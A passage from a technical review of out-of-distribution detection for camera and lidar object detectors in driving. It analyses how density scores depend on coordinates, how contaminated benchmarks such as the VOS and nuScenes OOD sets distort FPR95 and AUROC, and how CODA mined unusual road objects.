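The density becomes 0.02 × 10² = 2 at 10 m and 0.004 × 50² = 10 at 50 m. The object at 10 m now looks five times less familiar than the one at 50 m, although the two engineers have the same information. The order reverses because converting to inverse distance shrinks distant intervals more. The metre around 10 m contains about 2% of the objects and becomes an interval about 0.01 wide, while the metre around 50 m contains only 0.4% of them but becomes an interval 0.0004 wide.

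Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, and so rank them in any order. For example, if the engineer replaces r with the share of training objects closer than r, every range has a density of 1 and no object looks unusual. The problem remains when a network is trained to map its inputs to a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, as some developers do. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

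The argument is one explanation for a known failure, in which density models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles did not flag pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the failure to badly estimated models. The disagreement is about whether house numbers can occur in the training distribution. If they never do, their true density is zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible and so gives each one a positive density. They are right, but an extremely small density would need an equally extreme change of coordinates to look normal, whereas a relative factor of 25 was enough in the lidar example. Coordinates therefore matter most for objects near the border between familiar and unfamiliar, which are also the hardest to classify by other means.

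### Do ratios or fixed features solve it?

One remedy is to divide the density by a background density, which describes where anomalies are likely to occur. The conversion factor r² then appears in both and cancels. The table assumes that anomalies are equally likely at every range up to 100 m:

| | 10 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Density of familiar objects in r | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Background density in r | 0.01 | 0.01 |
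| Density of familiar objects in u | 2 | 10 |
| Background density in u | 1 | 25 |
| Ratio, in either coordinate | 2 | 0.4 |

The object at 50 m is now less familiar than the one at 10 m in both descriptions. But with a background uniform in u, the object at 10 m would again be less familiar. As Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, the ratio removes the dependence on coordinates only after someone has guessed how anomalies are distributed. The learnability results require the same kind of assumption, and a density ratio at least makes that assumption explicit.

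Counting objects in bins also works. The one-metre bin around 10 m contains 2% of the objects whether the file stores range r or inverse range u. But someone still has to choose the bins, and bins of equal width in r group the objects differently from bins of equal width in u.

A benchmark could instead require all monitors to use the same feature space, which would make their scores comparable, but the features might still be unsuitable. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training did not require the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. In their ImageNet tests, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, an advantage that a real monitor does not have. Even this classifier could not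 cleanly separate the harder sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong because a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features, although no monitor can recover a difference that the network has discarded.

### When each sensor sees something familiar

With two sensors, an object can be new even though neither sensor records anything unusual. For example, a life-size photograph of a person on a board standing in the road looks like a pedestrian in the camera image and like a flat panel, such as the back of a road sign, in the lidar data. Each recording is ordinary on its own, but it is unusual for one object to have the appearance of a pedestrian and the shape of a flat panel.

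The camera reading c and the lidar reading l can each be common while the pair (c, l) is rare or absent. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training objects look like people in the camera data and 50 look like flat panels in the lidar data, but none does both. If the readings were independent, about 10 objects would. When a new object has both readings, a monitor that scores each sensor separately gives neither a high score, because 20% of the training objects share the camera reading and 5% share the lidar reading. Adding the two scores or taking the higher one does not help, so the monitor has to score the pair.

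Le Lan and Dinh treat an input as one representation of an underlying object, and argue that an invertible change of representation should not alter whether the object counts as anomalous. This argument does not cover a single sensor's recording, which is not invertible. A camera, for example, can produce nearly the same image of a real pedestrian and of a board with a pedestrian pictured on it. Lidar supplies the missing information about shape, but the monitor can use it only if it can match the lidar points to the corresponding parts of the image.

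How new the combination is also depends on the training data. City recordings contain advertisements on buses and shelters, many of which are flat pictures of people. A monitor that processes only a small crop may therefore classify the board as familiar, while one that also processes the surrounding road may not. The vehicle may brake unnecessarily for the board, which is a nuisance, but a panel printed with a picture of an empty road would be far more dangerous because the vehicle might not brake for it.

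A test set made only of strange-looking objects does not isolate this ability, because a monitor can detect them with one sensor. A tester could instead swap the lidar points of familiar objects, for example by pairing the image of a pedestrian with the points of a sign. If the swap only reshuffles the pairs, the camera and lidar readings keep their original distributions, so any monitor that uses only one sensor scores an AUROC of 0.5. Some of the pairs would be physically impossible, so the test would also need real boards and mannequins.

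## Audits: in-distribution objects inside out-of-distribution test sets

The simplest way to build an OOD test set for an object detector is to collect photographs that contain none of its classes. Any box the detector then draws is a mistake, and a monitor should reject it. This method requires no object labels, but it fails if the photographs do contain objects from those classes. Two teams checked the most widely used test set of this kind and found people, cars and dining tables in it.

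### The VOS benchmark

Du and colleagues released the test set with VOS, a method that trains a detector to tell real objects from artificial outliers sampled from unlikely regions of the detector's feature space. Three years later, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) wrote in *FindMeIfYouCan* that they knew of no other benchmark for this task.

It comes in two versions. In one, the detector learns the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, which include people, cars, cats and dining tables. In the other, it learns the 10 classes of BDD-100k: pedestrians, riders, six kinds of vehicle, traffic lights and traffic signs. The OOD images come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of general photographs.

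| | PASCAL VOC as ID | BDD-100k as ID |
|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 16,551 | 69,853 |
| ID test images | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| OOD images from MS-COCO | 930 | 1,880 |
| OOD images from OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,761 |

The evaluation has three steps:

1. The detector processes the ID test images. Every box it draws counts as ID, and the tester sets the monitor's threshold to keep 95% of these boxes.
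2. The detector processes the OOD images. Every box it draws counts as OOD.
3. The share of the OOD boxes that the monitor accepts is the FPR95 (with ID as the positive class).

Each box therefore gets the same ID or OOD label as its image. If a photograph of a camel also shows a parked car, and the detector correctly identifies the car, the benchmark still counts that box as OOD, so a monitor that accepts the box is marked wrong. This rule requires OOD images that contain no objects from ID classes, and Du and colleagues report that they checked the images by hand to make sure of this.

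### The automated audit

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated why monitors performed so poorly on YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. They suspected the test data, so they audited the OpenImages part of the benchmark. They used a second detector, trained on the more than 500 categories of OpenImages V7, to search all the images for in-distribution classes.

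Of 1,852 images, 104 (5.62%) contained at least one ID object. The search found 220 such objects, which He and colleagues report made up 12.75% of all detections for the model trained on PASCAL VOC and 13.77% for the one trained on BDD-100k. Including the 104 images raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for the PASCAL VOC model and 5.58 for the BDD-100k model.

Contaminated images can make up one in 18 images but supply one in eight detections, because detectors respond most to the classes they were trained on. The percentages imply about 1,725 detections for PASCAL VOC and 1,600 for BDD-100k, or less than one per image, whereas the contaminated images hold more than two ID objects each. Many of the other images produce no detections. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, another detector trained on BDD-100k drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages pictures, so its AUROC and FPR95 depended on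 the remaining 41%.

Some details of the audit are unclear. Its 1,852 images are 91 more than Du and colleagues list. He and colleagues report the same 220 objects for both training sets, although a chair is ID for PASCAL VOC and OOD for BDD-100k, and a traffic light is the reverse. If the 220 came from the second detector and the totals from the monitored detectors, the two percentages are only approximate, because two detectors rarely find exactly the same objects. The contamination is clearly large enough to matter, but 13% is a rough estimate.

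### How contamination changes the scores

He et al. prove that if an OOD image contains n ID objects and the detector finds each one with probability α, the image adds an expected αn false errors. With five parked cars and α = 0.8, the expected number is four. A better detector finds more of the cars and so is counted as making more errors.

The lemma doesn't account for the monitor, which rejects a few of the cars. If the monitor's threshold keeps 95% of ID boxes, 0.95αn is a closer estimate, which gives 3.8 errors in the example.

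The same reasoning gives the effect on FPR95. Let c be the share of boxes in the OOD set that actually contain ID objects, and F the true FPR95, which is the share of genuinely OOD boxes that the monitor accepts. If the contaminating objects resemble those in the ID test set, the monitor accepts 95% of them. Adding the two groups gives:

reported FPR95 = (1 − c) × F + c × 0.95

Suppose a detector draws 1,600 boxes, 220 of them around ID objects, and the true FPR95 is 50%. The monitor accepts 690 of the 1,380 OOD boxes and 209 (95%) of the 220 ID boxes. Because the test set counts all 1,600 boxes as OOD, the reported FPR95 is 899/1,600, or 56.2%.

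Subtracting F from both sides shows that the inflation is c × (0.95 − F), which depends on how good the monitor is. For the same 220 boxes in 1,600:

| True FPR95 | Reported FPR95 | Inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1% | 13.1 |
| 20% | 30.3% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 56.2% | 6.2 |
| 80% | 82.1% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 95.0% | 0 |

Because this OOD test set contains ID objects, even a perfect monitor's FPR95 cannot fall below 13.1%, though the FPR95 of a monitor that guesses at random is unaffected. An ID object in the OOD set outscores a random ID object only half the time, so the reported AUROC is (1 − c) times the true one plus c/2, where c is the fraction of the OOD set that is ID. This limits a perfect monitor's AUROC to 93.1%.

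The formula keeps monitors in the same order as long as they are used on the same detector and accept the contaminating objects equally often. On PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 51.3% for VOS and 58.7% for the energy score on an ordinary detector. If c was 12.75% for both, the true figures were about 44.9% and 53.4%. VOS still has the lower rate, and both monitors are somewhat better than published, but they still accept about half of the detector's mistakes. This is only a rough correction, since c comes from a YOLO model and Du and colleagues used Faster R-CNN.

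### Does the formula match the audit?

The two measured inflations can serve as a check. For BDD-100k, a contamination share of 13.77% and an inflation of 5.58 points imply a true FPR95 of 54.5% and a reported FPR95 of 60.1%, both of which are ordinary for this benchmark.

For PASCAL VOC, a share of 12.75% and an inflation of 9.85 points imply a true FPR95 of 17.7% and a reported one of 27.6%, which are implausibly low. He and colleagues don't name the monitor behind their inflation figures, but the best of the seven they tested on PASCAL VOC and OpenImages had an FPR95 of 53.1%. That monitor, BAM, checks whether an object's features fall within ranges seen in the ID data. At its FPR95, the formula predicts an inflation of 6.1 points, nearly four below the measured value.

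The difference probably comes from how He and colleagues cleaned the set. They removed 104 whole images with every box in them, whereas the formula removes 220 boxes. An image with one recognised person may also contain other people whom the search missed, or a genuine mistake that the monitor accepted. For BAM, removing about 100 more accepted boxes, or about one per image, would close the gap. A higher acceptance rate for the ID objects would not close it, since even at 100% the inflation would be only 6.9 points.

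A simpler explanation is a mix-up of units. An early version of the paper gives the inflation as "9.85%", and a relative increase of that size would fit a true FPR95 of 53.6%, close to that of the best monitors. But the extended version gives the figure in percentage points. An outsider can't settle the question without the monitor's name and the number of boxes in the removed images.

### Unfamiliar objects in the ID data

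The ID test images, which are used to set the threshold, also contain OOD objects. He and colleagues found penguins and camels that were unlabelled because the annotators had marked only the listed classes. If the detector mistakes a camel for a horse and the monitor rejects the box, the benchmark counts the rejection as a false alarm. To estimate how common such objects are, He and colleagues used a pre-trained detector, which found at least one in 16.52% of the BDD-100k test images and 8.69% of those in PASCAL VOC.

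They illustrate the effect with a monitor that measures how far a box's features lie from the average of all boxes in the ID images. The tester starts with a large radius around this average and shrinks it until 5% of these boxes lie outside. Camels far from the average make up part of the 5%, so the tester stops shrinking the radius too early. More OOD objects then fall inside it, and FPR95 rises.

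This effect could be large on BDD-100k, where He and colleagues estimated that the test images contain 185,945 ID objects and 8,129 OOD objects. If each has one box, the threshold has to reject 5% of 194,074 boxes, or about 9,704. If a monitor gave all the OOD objects the highest scores, 8,129 of the rejected boxes would be OOD and about 1,575 would be ID. The monitor would therefore have to keep 99.2% of the real ID objects, a much stricter condition than the 95% in the name FPR95. Here too, contamination would affect a poor monitor less, because its scores mix the OOD objects with the ID ones.

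The thorough remedy is to label the OOD objects in the ID images, but He and colleagues consider this impractical for the nearly 200,000 predictions on BDD-100k. They mention an easier rule that counts every box outside the labelled objects as OOD. This rule would correctly count the camels as OOD, but it would also count a distant car that the annotators had skipped and boxes drawn around empty road.

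Correctly labelled ID objects also raise the threshold if they look unusual. In PASCAL VOC, birds with rare shapes or colours often had very high OOD scores, sometimes higher than those of most OOD objects. He et al. removed such outliers from each class and repeated the test. KNN scores an object by its distance to the most similar training examples, and its FPR95 fell from 53.8% to 44.7%. BAM improved by about as much, while the energy score's FPR95 stayed at 93%.

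He and colleagues recommend publishing results with and without the outliers. The result that includes outliers deserves more weight, because an odd-looking bird is still a bird, and a monitor in traffic should accept a pedestrian in a carnival costume. Their method of selecting outliers also favours some monitors. They identified outliers by distance, citing the same paper for this technique as for KNN, and KNN gained the most.

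### A second audit, by hand

Montoya and colleagues cleaned the same benchmark, including the MS-COCO part. They first removed images whose labels included an ID class and then inspected the rest one by one. In total, people or parts of people appeared in 106 images, dining tables in 142 and other ID classes in four.

Searching the labels isn't enough to find every in-distribution object, because the annotators had labelled the spoons, pizzas and wine glasses but not the table underneath. BDD-100k has no class for tables, so Montoya and colleagues removed only the images with people from the version for that dataset. This left 1,873 images from MS-COCO and 1,695 from OpenImages, 7 and 66 fewer than Du and colleagues list.

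The two audits gave different results. He and colleagues show an OpenImages picture containing cars, but Montoya and colleagues do not list cars among the overlapping classes. For BDD-100k, the manual check removed 3.7% of the OpenImages pictures, while the automated check found in-distribution objects in 5.6%. Both checks probably missed some of these objects, because people overlook small objects after viewing hundreds of pictures and detectors miss objects that their training did not prepare them for.

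Comparing results on the old and new sets doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, because Montoya and colleagues also added images and split the PASCAL VOC version into "near" and "far" objects. They used the same trained Faster R-CNN as Du and colleagues. On the OpenImages pictures, the energy score's FPR95 fell from 58.7% to 57.9% for near objects and 52.6% for far ones, but the FPR95 of softmax confidence rose from 73.1% to 90.4% for near objects and 87.9% for far ones. By the formula, removing ID objects should lower any FPR95 that is already below 95%, so the new images or a difference in implementation must explain the rise.

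Even after cleaning, the benchmark also never penalises a detector for ignoring an unknown object. Montoya and colleagues therefore added measures based on the labelled boxes of the unknown objects. On average, the monitors found and correctly flagged about 14% of the near objects. In the BDD-100k version, this share was only 3% to 9%, depending on the type of monitor. A monitor can thus have a good FPR95 on this benchmark and still miss nearly every unknown object in the images.

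### The precedent from ImageNet

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had found the same problem in image classification two years earlier. For *In or Out?* (2023), they checked 400 random images from each of 12 OOD test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and counted those that showed an ID object, even in the background. The share was above 50% in three sets: Places (59.5%), Species (57.0%) and the easy part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (53.4%). It was below 5% in only two.

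They distinguish two kinds of contamination. Categorical contamination occurs when a whole class in the OOD set belongs to an ID class. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Incidental contamination occurs when an ID object appears in a picture of something else, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. Categorical contamination can be found by comparing lists of classes, but finding incidental contamination requires looking at the images. The cars and people in the VOS benchmark are mostly incidental contamination.

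One of their examples shows how a contaminated image can reverse a comparison between classifiers. The photograph shows a flying fox, which is OOD, but the oranges in the background belong to an ImageNet class. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as an error. A weaker classifier labelled the image a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that its monitor rejected the image, which the test counted as a success.

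When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the false positive rate (FPR95) fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was the better monitor and improved more, as the formula predicts. Because 57% of the images were contaminated, even a perfect monitor would have had a reported FPR95 of about 54%.

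They concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult OOD set without checking it by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem the set is meant to pose. Their set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and they inspected every image by hand. The screen displayed a classifier's five best guesses for each image to help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They dropped every ambiguous image and researched difficult cases in dictionaries and Wikipedia. They kept the northern elephant seal, for instance, because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion, an ImageNet class.

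*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) ran 21 monitors on one strong classifier. The best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 12.2% on a pool of 2,715 images that the NINCO team had cleaned from 11 older sets. The paper's own benchmark makes use of the reverse fault, unfamiliar images in the ID data, by taking its OOD images from the ImageNet validation set. The best FPR95 on this benchmark was about 64%, 3.8 times that on NINCO. Clean test sets can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a low FPR95 on one is weak evidence of a low FPR95 on another.

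*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes the opposite leak, in which a benchmark designer declares a class OOD but leaves its examples in the data used to fit the monitor. The monitor then learns to treat the class as normal and gives it low OOD scores. ID objects in the test set bring a good monitor's results closer to chance, whereas this leak can invert the scores, making the OOD class look more familiar than the rest. Anyone who creates an OOD class by relabelling part of a dataset also has to remove that class from the data used to fit the monitor.

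### Why driving images are harder to clean

A typical ImageNet photograph shows one main object, but BDD-100k images contain almost 19 ID objects on average. A camel on a city street is likely to appear together with cars, pedestrians and traffic signs. If a benchmark labels whole images as ID or OOD, its designer has to discard this picture and almost every other street scene, which leaves an OOD set that looks less like real road scenes.

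Montoya and colleagues compared the image collections using CLIP, a network that places similar pictures close together, and found that BDD-100k was further from its OOD images than PASCAL VOC was from its OOD images. A monitor may therefore only need to detect the change of camera. Road recordings avoid this problem but are also contaminated, for example by the cones and barriers in the CODA sets.

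Class boundaries can also be unclear. Montoya and colleagues list forks both as a sign of a dining table, which is ID, and as an OOD object similar to one, so the decision depends on how much of the table is visible. They count a human hand as a person but clothing as a separate object that resembles one. Similarly, a designer using BDD-100k must decide whether a golf cart is a car, whether a mannequin is a pedestrian and whether a car on a billboard counts. Bitterwolf and colleagues could drop doubtful images, but a vehicle will encounter these objects, and they are among the cases where a monitor would be most useful.

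Pretraining also causes contamination that inspecting the test images cannot reveal. Developers usually build a detector from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet has classes for camels, zebras and red foxes. After further training on BDD-100k, the detector has no label for a camel, but its features may still represent camels well. The camel is OOD under the label-set definition but arguably ID under the definition based on training data. Some newer networks learn from huge, unpublished collections of web data, so outsiders cannot find out which objects are new to those networks.

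It is hard to say how much this distorts results. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on larger datasets generally helped monitors, especially those that use a network's features, and that the type of pretraining mattered a lot. More data may simply produce better features, but the networks may also have seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pretraining. In that case, the improvement would not extend to objects that were also missing from the pretraining data. The formula for FPR95 does not cover this problem, because the boxes do contain objects outside the label set. A benchmark designer could require entrants to name their pretraining data, and could add a detector trained from scratch for comparison.

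### Can a detector certify the data for another detector?

He et al. responded to their audit with an automatic filter. The user lists the categories to collect, and a program downloads candidate images. YOLOE, an open-vocabulary detector that can look for any class a user types in, then searches the images for objects from the ID classes. The program discards an image if YOLOE finds an ID class with a confidence of at least 0.25 or if the existing labels contain one. Checking the remaining images by hand is optional.

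They used the filter to build two sets of 1,000 images from more than 500 OpenImages categories. Near-OoD contains objects that resemble the training classes. Far-OoD contains very different objects and backgrounds with no recognisable object. The method is repeatable and needs few resources, and a developer with a different list of classes can produce a new test set quickly. It also finds unlabelled objects that a search of the labels would miss.

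But YOLOE makes mistakes, and they bias the test in two directions. Suppose 200 candidate images each contain one ID object and YOLOE finds 90% of them. The other 20 images stay in the set, and their ID objects are likely to be small, half hidden or unusual. If the monitored detector also misses these objects, they have almost no effect on the result, because α in the lemma is close to zero. A better detector will find them, and the benchmark will count those correct detections as errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues warned that contaminated sets are not "future proof" for this reason.

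YOLOE can also detect an ID object where there is none. If it labels a horse as a pedestrian, the program discards the photograph, even though the benchmark is meant to provoke this mistake. He et al. report that a detector trained on BDD-100k made over 1,000 such errors on a set of horse pictures. Detectors with similar designs and training data often fail on the same images, so the filter may remove the images that are hardest for the model being tested.

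The risk is real here because YOLOE belongs to the same family as YOLOv10, the study's main detector. Among the detectors trained on BDD-100k, YOLOv10 drew 701 boxes on Near-OoD, compared with 2,576 for Faster R-CNN and 3,145 for RT-DETR, which has a different design. A filter that removed images that confuse YOLO models in particular would produce such a gap, but this is weak evidence because some detectors draw more boxes than others.

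Leftover ID objects also matter more as the results improve. He and colleagues trained YOLOv10 to treat objects similar to its classes as background and added KNN as a monitor, which together reduced the boxes on Near-OoD from 701 to 80. Twenty real pedestrians or cars would be 3% of the original boxes but could be up to a quarter of the final ones. The published results also need checking. For BDD-100k, the extended paper gives Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR identical FPR95 values to four decimal places for all seven monitors on both new sets, which is almost certainly a copying error.

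Checking a random sample by hand would make the filter much more trustworthy. If someone inspected 400 random images from a finished set, as Bitterwolf et al. did, and found no ID object, the contaminated share would be below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. He et al. give no such estimate for their two sets. A tester could also label each detected box. The original benchmark has about 1,600 detections, few enough for one person to check. With a label for each box, a parked car next to a camel would count as an ID object, so the designer could keep street scenes in the OOD set.

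## Relabelled recordings: treating rare or excluded classes as unknown

Large driving datasets already contain some unusual objects recorded in ordinary traffic, such as strollers, dogs and debris. The easiest way to test a monitor on real camera and lidar data is to treat some of the objects in such a dataset as unknown. Because each object has its own label, street scenes with both familiar and unfamiliar objects can stay in the test set. The sensors and roads are also the same for both kinds of object.

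Researchers choose the unknown objects in three ways:

- In class exclusion, they withhold a labelled class from training and bring it back for the test.
- In a void-class benchmark, they use objects that the annotators labelled but the official scoring leaves out, usually because there are too few examples.
- In mining, they run software over a large set of recordings to find candidates, which people then review.

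Class exclusion provides plenty of labels, but the excluded class often resembles the remaining ones. In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) criticise an earlier study for using the vans and trucks in the KITTI dataset as unknowns, because both are vehicles and testing on them reveals little about performance on more varied objects.

A designer also has to decide what to do with training recordings that show the unknown objects. If the designer removes only the labels, the detector still trains on the objects and learns to treat them as background. Removing the recordings as well avoids this but leaves less training data.

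### The nuScenes OOD benchmark

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, removed the recordings. Earlier work on lidar detectors had pasted unfamiliar objects into point clouds, which left no shadow behind the object and gave its points the wrong echo strengths. A monitor could use either clue. Kösel and colleagues instead used the void classes of nuScenes, in five steps:

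1. The ten classes of the official detection benchmark are ID and the nine void classes are OOD.
2. The designer removes training data that contain an OOD object, about 35% of the total.
3. CenterPoint, a 3D detector, learns from the remaining data and then processes the 150 validation drives.
4. A box counts if its centre, seen from above, is less than 0.5 m from the centre of a labelled object. It takes that object's label, ID or OOD, and the scoring ignores all other boxes.
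5. The scoring uses FPR95 with ID as the positive class, together with AUROC and AP.

The smaller training set did little harm. The detector's average precision, averaged over the known classes, fell from 55.6% to 54.1%.

The validation set has 4,513 OOD objects:

| Void class | Objects |
|---|---|
| Pushable or pullable object, such as a wheeled bin | 3,332 |
| Debris | 620 |
| Bicycle rack | 274 |
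| Stroller | 131 |
| Police vehicle | 73 |
| Animal | 37 |
| Ambulance | 30 |
| Personal mobility device | 16 |
| Wheelchair | 0 |

Almost three quarters of them belong to one class, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a monitor notices bins and trolleys. The number of distinct objects is also much smaller than 4,513. The validation set has about 40 labelled frames per drive, and a single stroller can appear in dozens of them. The 37 animals may be only a few dogs. (The ID classes add up to 187,528 objects, although the paper prints a total of 204,528.)

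Police vehicles and ambulances are doubtful choices for unknown classes because cars and trucks are in-distribution. A monitor that accepts a police car as a car makes an error under this protocol, but the automated vehicle would probably treat the police car correctly. Kösel and colleagues had the opposite problem when their monitor flagged a mail van. This counts as a false alarm, but they defend it because the van looks unlike other trucks.

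### What the monitors scored

Kösel and colleagues trained their own monitor on artificial unknowns. They rescaled half of the known objects with at least five lidar points, changing length, width and height independently. Each scaling factor was between 0.1 and 0.5 with 80% probability, and otherwise between 1.5 and 3. The monitor is a small network that uses the detector's internal features, box dimensions and class scores to separate the distorted objects from the real ones. It adds about 2 milliseconds to the detector's running time.

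Two years later, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) tested a second method on the same benchmark in *ALOOD*. The method uses CLIP's text encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers, and learns to map the detector's features for a car, for example, close to the encoding of "This object is a car". An object that matches none of the ten known classes gets a high OOD score. They also added a second version of CenterPoint, which groups lidar points into vertical pillars instead of small 3D cells (voxels).

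The table combines the two sets of results, in per cent. AP treats OOD as the positive class.

| Monitor | FPR95, voxels | AUROC, voxels | AP, voxels | FPR95, pillars | AUROC, pillars | AP, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 63.0 | 85.1 | 7.9 | 70.5 | 85.2 | 10.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 44.6 | 88.9 | 13.7 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 19.3 |
| ODIN (softened softmax) | 48.6 | 87.8 | 11.1 | 56.5 | 88.8 | 14.4 |
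| Highest raw score | 55.9 | 85.9 | 10.0 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 11.2 |
| Energy score | 73.8 | 82.2 | 5.3 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 5.7 |
| Density model of features | 85.9 | 67.0 | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Rescaled objects | 37.0 | 89.0 | 24.7 | 66.7 | 84.2 | 10.2 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 | 90.2 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 91.2 | 24.7 |

On the voxel detector, the two trained monitors perform almost equally, and each accepts more than a third of the unknown objects. On the pillar detector, the rescaling method's FPR95 rises by 30 points, making it much worse than plain softmax confidence. Results had varied by only about 0.2 points across five training runs with different random seeds, so a small error bar is little evidence that a result will carry over to another detector.

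Kösel and colleagues attribute the rescaling method's good results on the voxel detector partly to the many small OOD objects in the validation set. The method mostly shrinks objects, so its artificial unknowns are similar in size to the majority class.

The energy score does worse than softmax on both detectors, although it easily separated the deer from the car in the earlier example. A likely reason is that a distant pedestrian with few lidar points also gets low raw scores for every class, so the energy score flags the pedestrian as unknown.

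### Most unknown objects never receive a score

The protocol scores a monitor only on objects that the detector has found. Soum-Fontez and colleagues ran CenterPoint on nuScenes, where only one lidar sweep in four contains an unknown object. They could match boxes to just 12.9% of the unknown objects (about 580 of 4,513), compared with 45.0% of the known ones. They object that the original paper does not report this match rate.

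A low hit rate also worsens the earlier problem of police vehicles and ambulances. These make up only 2.3% of the OOD objects, but a detector trained on cars and trucks should find them easily. If it finds 45% of them, they make up about 46 of the 580 matched objects, or 8%. By the contamination formula, even a monitor that rejects every other OOD object would then have an FPR95 of about 7.5%.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues moved to Argoverse 2, a dataset with denser point clouds, and used 11 rare classes as unknowns, including dogs, wheelchairs and school buses. They then varied the matching rule while keeping the same monitoring method:

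| Matching rule | Unknown objects matched | FPR95 | AUROC | Unknown objects matched and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence of at least 0.5, distance up to 0.5 m | 7.6% | 32.6% | 93.6% | 5.1% |
| Detector confidence of at least 0.3, distance up to 2 m | 26.2% | 51.1% | 88.6% | 12.8% |
| Lowest confidence limit, distance up to 2 m | 38.9% | 62.8% | 84.9% | 14.5% |

The last column is the share of objects matched multiplied by the share of those that the monitor rejects. Under the strictest matching rule, the monitor gets the best FPR95 and AUROC but catches the fewest unknown objects, because the rule drops the difficult ones from the test. Papers with different matching rules can't be compared on FPR95 alone. Soum-Fontez and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to publish the detector's recall and both matching limits.

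These figures are also optimistic because the monitor was trained on labelled examples of the unknown classes. When Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained it on rescaled objects instead, its FPR95 on Argoverse 2 was 75.3%.

Their comparison with the earlier design of Kösel and colleagues needs caution. With the same labelled examples, the earlier design had the lower FPR95 (43.2% against 51.1%) and the higher AP for unknown objects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues still prefer their own design because its AP for known objects was 99.7%, against 70.5% for the earlier one. But when unknown objects are as rare as they are here, even a monitor that ranked all of them as the most familiar would have an AP of around 90% for known objects, so the 70.5% is probably a calculation error. Soum-Fontez and colleagues also interpret it as damage to the detector's performance on known classes, which can't be right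 because the detector was frozen.

Giving the monitor the annotators' boxes avoids the matching problem, and another nuScenes study did this, according to the review by Li and colleagues. Every unknown object then gets a score, but a vehicle in traffic doesn't have these boxes.

### CODA: mining a million scenes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, searched for unusual objects instead of relying only on existing labels. An object qualified if it blocked, or was about to block, the vehicle's path and was also novel. Novel meant that it belonged to none of the common classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle) or was an odd example of one. The 1,500 scenes contain 5,937 such objects in 34 classes:

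| Part | Scenes | Objects | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-KITTI | 309 | 399 | 6 |
| CODA-nuScenes | 134 | 1,125 | 17 |
| CODA-ONCE | 1,057 | 4,413 | 32 |

For KITTI and nuScenes, the candidates came from existing labels of uncommon objects. ONCE has a million scenes, so Li and colleagues wrote a program to narrow them down. It deletes ground-level lidar points, groups the rest into clusters and projects each cluster onto the camera image as a box. It then discards boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings or vegetation, and boxes that overlap an object which a detector recognises as a common class. About 10% of the scenes remained. People examined these and kept 0.1% of the original million, and two other annotators checked each annotator's labels.

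The program makes the search practical but, like the YOLOE filter, it discards objects that a detector mistakes for known ones, such as a fallen statue labelled as a pedestrian. Annotators could add missed objects, but only in scenes they had already selected. Deleting the ground points also removes flat objects, and Li and colleagues did this partly to exclude tin cans and small branches.

Lidar helped to find the objects, but the final labels are 2D boxes in the camera image. A tester can't use them to check whether a 3D detector placed its box at the right distance, or which lidar points belong to the object. The annotators also labelled only the unusual objects, so an ordinary car in the same image has no CODA label. Li and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of labelled objects found, rather than precision. For the same reason, the ID boxes needed to set a monitor's threshold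 have to come from the labels of the original datasets.

The best detector had an average recall of only 12.8% over a range of overlap requirements, compared with 40.4% on its own dataset, BDD-100k. Even when a box had to overlap the object by just half, no detector found more than about a quarter of the objects, so a monitor that scores boxes would miss the rest.

### When the unknown object was in the training data

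Most of CODA's objects are traffic cones and barriers, which may also appear in training data. Nekrasov and colleagues accept this overlap for open-set segmentation but object to it for anomaly segmentation, where the object should be new to the model. The two tasks correspond to the label-set and training-data definitions of OOD, respectively.

Cones and barriers are known classes in the nuScenes OOD benchmark, which has 15,597 cones and 26,992 barriers among its ID objects, so a detector trained on nuScenes should recognise them. CODA counts both as novel because its list of common classes comes from another dataset, SODA10M. Anyone who tests a nuScenes detector on CODA has to remove both classes first.

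Void objects cause a subtler problem. Training penalises a detector each time it draws a box around an unlabelled wheeled bin, so it learns to ignore bins. A bin in the test set is then outside the label set but not new to the detector, like the unlabelled dog. A monitor can therefore perform better or worse on the bin than it would on a new object.

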